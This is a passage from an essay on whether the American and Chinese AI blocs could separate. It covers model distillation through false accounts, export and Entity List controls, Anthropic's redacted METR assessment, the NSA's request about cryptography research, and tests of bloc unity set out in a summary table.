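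Blocking foreign models is much harder than restricting the export of domestic ones. An American ban on using Chinese models would have to be enforced against every company and programmer who had downloaded one, and the makers of Cursor have already shown that an American product can run on a Chinese base model without its users noticing.

If developers stopped publishing weights, others could still distil their models by training new ones on the outputs. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would restrict foreign organisations from using leading American models in this way. American copyright law generally doesn't protect text that no human wrote, so AI companies currently rely mainly on their terms of service, which are hard to enforce against an anonymous customer in another country.

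There are two obvious places to enforce such a law. One is the account, where providers can check identities and payments, limit the number of questions, and look for accounts that behave alike. The 24,000 or so false accounts that Anthropic reported in February, and attributed to three Chinese developers, averaged roughly 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could send that many in a few weeks, so most of the accounts might have looked normal on their own. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan says in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) that this is the central difficulty, because legitimate use is hard to tell from copying on an industrial scale. Still, Anthropic found the accounts, so distillation leaves more of a trace than the Caixin author suggests.

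The other place is the company that benefits. The government can forbid Americans to trade with that company, or take the milder step of putting it on the Entity List, which means that exporters need a licence to send it American goods or technology. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025. The restrictions may have slowed the company, but it has since sold shares in Hong Kong and released several strong models.

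White objects that the bill would hurt American researchers and companies at least as much as Chinese ones, because many Americans build on the open models that result from distillation. The harm to Americans depends on how much distillation contributes to those models. Chan thinks distillation alone can't explain how close Kimi K3 is to the best American models, and the Chinese government calls the accusations groundless. If Chan is right, a perfectly enforced ban would help American companies less than they hope, but it would also do less harm to Americans who use Chinese models.

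### Secrecy without a border

A company can keep its knowledge separate from everyone else's, at home and abroad, by not sharing it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

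Those other developers include OpenAI and Google as well as Chinese companies. A researcher at OpenAI in San Francisco learned no more from the published report than a researcher in Beijing did. But both learned that Anthropic was making unusually fast progress, which may encourage them to look for the reason.

A halt in publication can reveal secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

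Secrecy about cryptography is more urgent, because a weakness in a code is useful to anyone who knows it. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their joint statement on 5 December did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

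Past secrets of this kind lasted for very different lengths of time. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers in Massachusetts invented it again four years later and published it, but GCHQ didn't disclose Cocks's work until 1997. In 1974, IBM researchers discovered a powerful method for attacking ciphers and kept it quiet at the NSA's request. Outsiders published it about fifteen years later.

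AI may shorten these delays. If a strong model can find a weakness by itself, someone might find the same one with an open-weight model once open models catch up, which could be within a year, judging by recent measurements. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar point that December, when she argued against slowing the research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. But secrets about how to train a model may last longer, because outsiders can't check a guess without using a lot of computing power.

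### The smallest set of cuts

Each test of unity would require a bloc to cut different links. To count as separate under the connection test, it would have to slow the flow of papers, people, model weights and model answers until foreign ideas took years to arrive. It could keep its cables and trade, and its people could still exchange personal photos with foreigners. Only North Korea comes close to this, and its government still gets the foreign ideas it wants most.

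If blocs count as one intelligence because they depend on each other, a bloc could separate while still reading every foreign paper, as long as it could make all its own essential components, including the machines that make chips. China is trying hardest to become self-sufficient and may be closest, but in 2026 it still relied mostly on Nvidia chips for training and had no working replacement for ASML's best chipmaking machines. The United States relies on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, and China has used its control over critical minerals to retaliate in trade disputes.

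Judged by common control, the United States and China are already separate, since neither takes orders from the other. A smaller country that wanted to make its own decisions about AI in a crisis would still need a copy of a good model and chips that no foreign government could switch off, in sufficient number to run it. Getting the chips would be harder than downloading the model.

Under integrated information theory, no set of cuts would give a bloc a mind of its own. Its people would have to exchange information more tightly than the parts of a single brain do, and cutting foreign links doesn't tighten that exchange. On Schwitzgebel's argument, a country might already be conscious with its foreign links intact.

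| Test | Smallest set of cuts | Is anyone near it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Slow papers, people, weights and answers until ideas take years to cross | Only North Korea, and only in part |
| Mutual dependence | Replace foreign machines, chips, tools and minerals | China is closest but not there |
| Common control | None for the United States and China; for others, a model and chips that no foreigner can switch off | The United States and China already pass; most countries do not |
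| Unity of consciousness | No cuts would be enough on integrated information theory; none may be needed on Schwitzgebel's argument | Nobody, or possibly every country |

Even a complete break between the American-led and Chinese-led groups would not put each group under a single controller. On the American side, the members of Pax Silica have signed only a non-binding declaration. When the US government's code-breakers asked OpenAI and Anthropic for a pause, the companies responded without announcing one.
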